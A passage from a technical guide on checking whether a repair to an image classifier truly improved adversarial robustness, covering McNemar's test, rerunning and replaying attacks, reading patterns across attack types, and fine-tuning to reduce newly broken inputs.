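The formula is an approximation that works poorly when few inputs change. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend the mid-p version of the test for small and moderate samples because the traditional exact version is too cautious. With 16 inputs fixed and 6 newly broken, the exact version gives a p-value of 5.2% and the mid-p version 3.5%.

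McNemar's test does not show whether the repair created new weaknesses. If the repair had fixed 125 inputs and newly broken another 125, the statistic would be zero, even though the results had changed for a quarter of all inputs. In the swap of CIFAR-10 classifiers described earlier, 144 old failures disappeared and 126 new ones appeared. This gives a statistic of 1.2, which chance alone would exceed about 27% of the time. The evidence for an average improvement is therefore weak, but the 126 new failures still need an explanation.

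#### Running the attack again on the original model

Many attacks use random starting points, so an attack can fail on an image in one run and succeed in the next. The owner can estimate how often this happens by rerunning the whole suite on the original model with new random starts.

Suppose 20 of the 550 inputs that withstood the first run fail in the second. The model did not change between the runs, so these are old weaknesses that the first run missed. About the same number would probably have appeared among the 100 even if the repair had done nothing, which leaves about 80 that need another explanation.

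The repair did not necessarily create 80 new weaknesses, because the second run uses the same methods as the first and will miss the same kinds of adversarial example. For example, if the original model also masks its gradients, both runs could fail on an image for the same reason.

#### Replaying the adversarial inputs

The owner can also test the original model on the adversarial versions of the 100 newly broken inputs that the suite found by attacking the repaired model. If the original gets one wrong, that weakness was there before the repair. Suppose it gets 35 wrong.

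For the other 65, the change that fools the repaired model does not fool the original, but a nearby one might. The owner can use each of these altered images as the starting point for a new attack on the original, within the same budget. Suppose this breaks another 15. Then 50 of the 100 inputs were already vulnerable before the repair. The owner should not also subtract the 20 found by chance in the second run, because many of them will be among these 50.

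It is just as useful to replay the original model's adversarial images on the repaired model. The suite found adversarial versions of 150 inputs on the original model and could not break those inputs after the repair. If 60 of the old adversarial images still fool the repaired model, the repair kept the suite's search from finding adversarial versions of those inputs but did not remove the weakness. A suite that includes the unrepaired model as a substitute for generating attacks will already have found these failures.

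The corrected table looks like this.

| | Robust after repair | Broken after repair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust before repair | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Broken before repair | 90 | 410 | 500 |
| Total | 540 | 460 | 1,000 |

Robust accuracy now rises from 50% to 54%. The average gain has hardly changed, but there are half as many apparent new weaknesses and 40% fewer apparent fixes, so an owner who looked only at the average would have missed both corrections.

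The 50 remaining inputs are candidates for new weaknesses, though a better attack might break the original model on some of them too. A certifier could settle some cases. If it proves that no change within the budget would have altered the original model's correct answer on an image, the failure after the repair is new. The 450 inputs that withstood every attack are also uncertain, because the suite may have missed new weaknesses in the repaired model.

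### Reading the pattern of results

The differences between attacks often help to explain what a repair did. The table lists common patterns and a sensible next test for each.

| Pattern after the repair | Likely explanation | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| A black-box attack overtakes the white-box attacks | The repair spoils the gradient | Replace or average the gradient of the added part |
| White-box attacks with different losses disagree widely | One loss is unsuitable, perhaps because of the size of the logits | Use the logit ratio |
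| Score-based attacks weaken but label-only attacks don't | The repair changed the scores and left the labels alone | Replay the old adversarial inputs |
| Old adversarial inputs stop working, but a direct attack succeeds as often as before | The weak points have moved | Replay the new inputs on the original |
| Fewer inputs are breakable, but more of them can reach one particular class | The repair redirects errors towards that class | Compare success rates for each target class |
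| All attacks weaken by a similar amount | The repair may have removed weaknesses | Use held-back attacks and attacks designed for the repair |

These are starting points and can mislead. The first pattern does not always mean that the gradient is broken. In Croce and Hein's results, Square Attack beat all three gradient attacks on eight of the nine networks for handwritten digits, by 0.6 to 5.6 points. One of these eight, in the last row of the earlier table, has a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. The best gradient attack reduced its accuracy to 94.88% and the whole suite reduced it to 93.96%, so the best gradient attack missed some adversarial examples but overestimated robust accuracy by at most 1.56 points.

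On CIFAR-10, Square Attack beat the gradient attacks on only one network in the main results, k-Winner-Take-All. On models with standard adversarial training, it usually left robust accuracy 5 to 10 points higher than the best gradient attack. The most useful comparison is therefore with the same model before the repair. If Square Attack left robust accuracy 8 points higher than the gradient attacks on the original model but 10 points lower on the repaired one, the repair has probably damaged the gradient. The repair probably doesn't explain Square Attack's lead if it was 2 points ahead before the repair and still is.

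Uniform improvement, the last pattern in the table, is the most encouraging, but all the attacks in a suite can miss the same weakness, as AutoAttack's did with dummy classes. Before accepting this result, the tester should check that each attack's definition of success matches what the complete system returns to the user.

### Reducing the number of new failures

An owner who finds too many newly broken inputs can fine-tune the new model with an extra penalty, as Angioni and colleagues do. At each step, they generate adversarial images and train the network to label them correctly, while the penalty keeps its logits close to those of the new model before fine-tuning. On adversarial images that the old model still classifies correctly, the penalty also keeps the logits close to the old model's, which preserves the old model's behaviour where it was robust.

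In their CIFAR-10 tests, this reduced new failures more effectively than the alternatives they tried. However, the penalty depends on the attack used in training. If that attack misses a weakness in the old model, the method will treat the old model as robust there and train the new one to copy it. Fine-tuning also changes the model again, so the owner has to rerun the whole suite afterwards.
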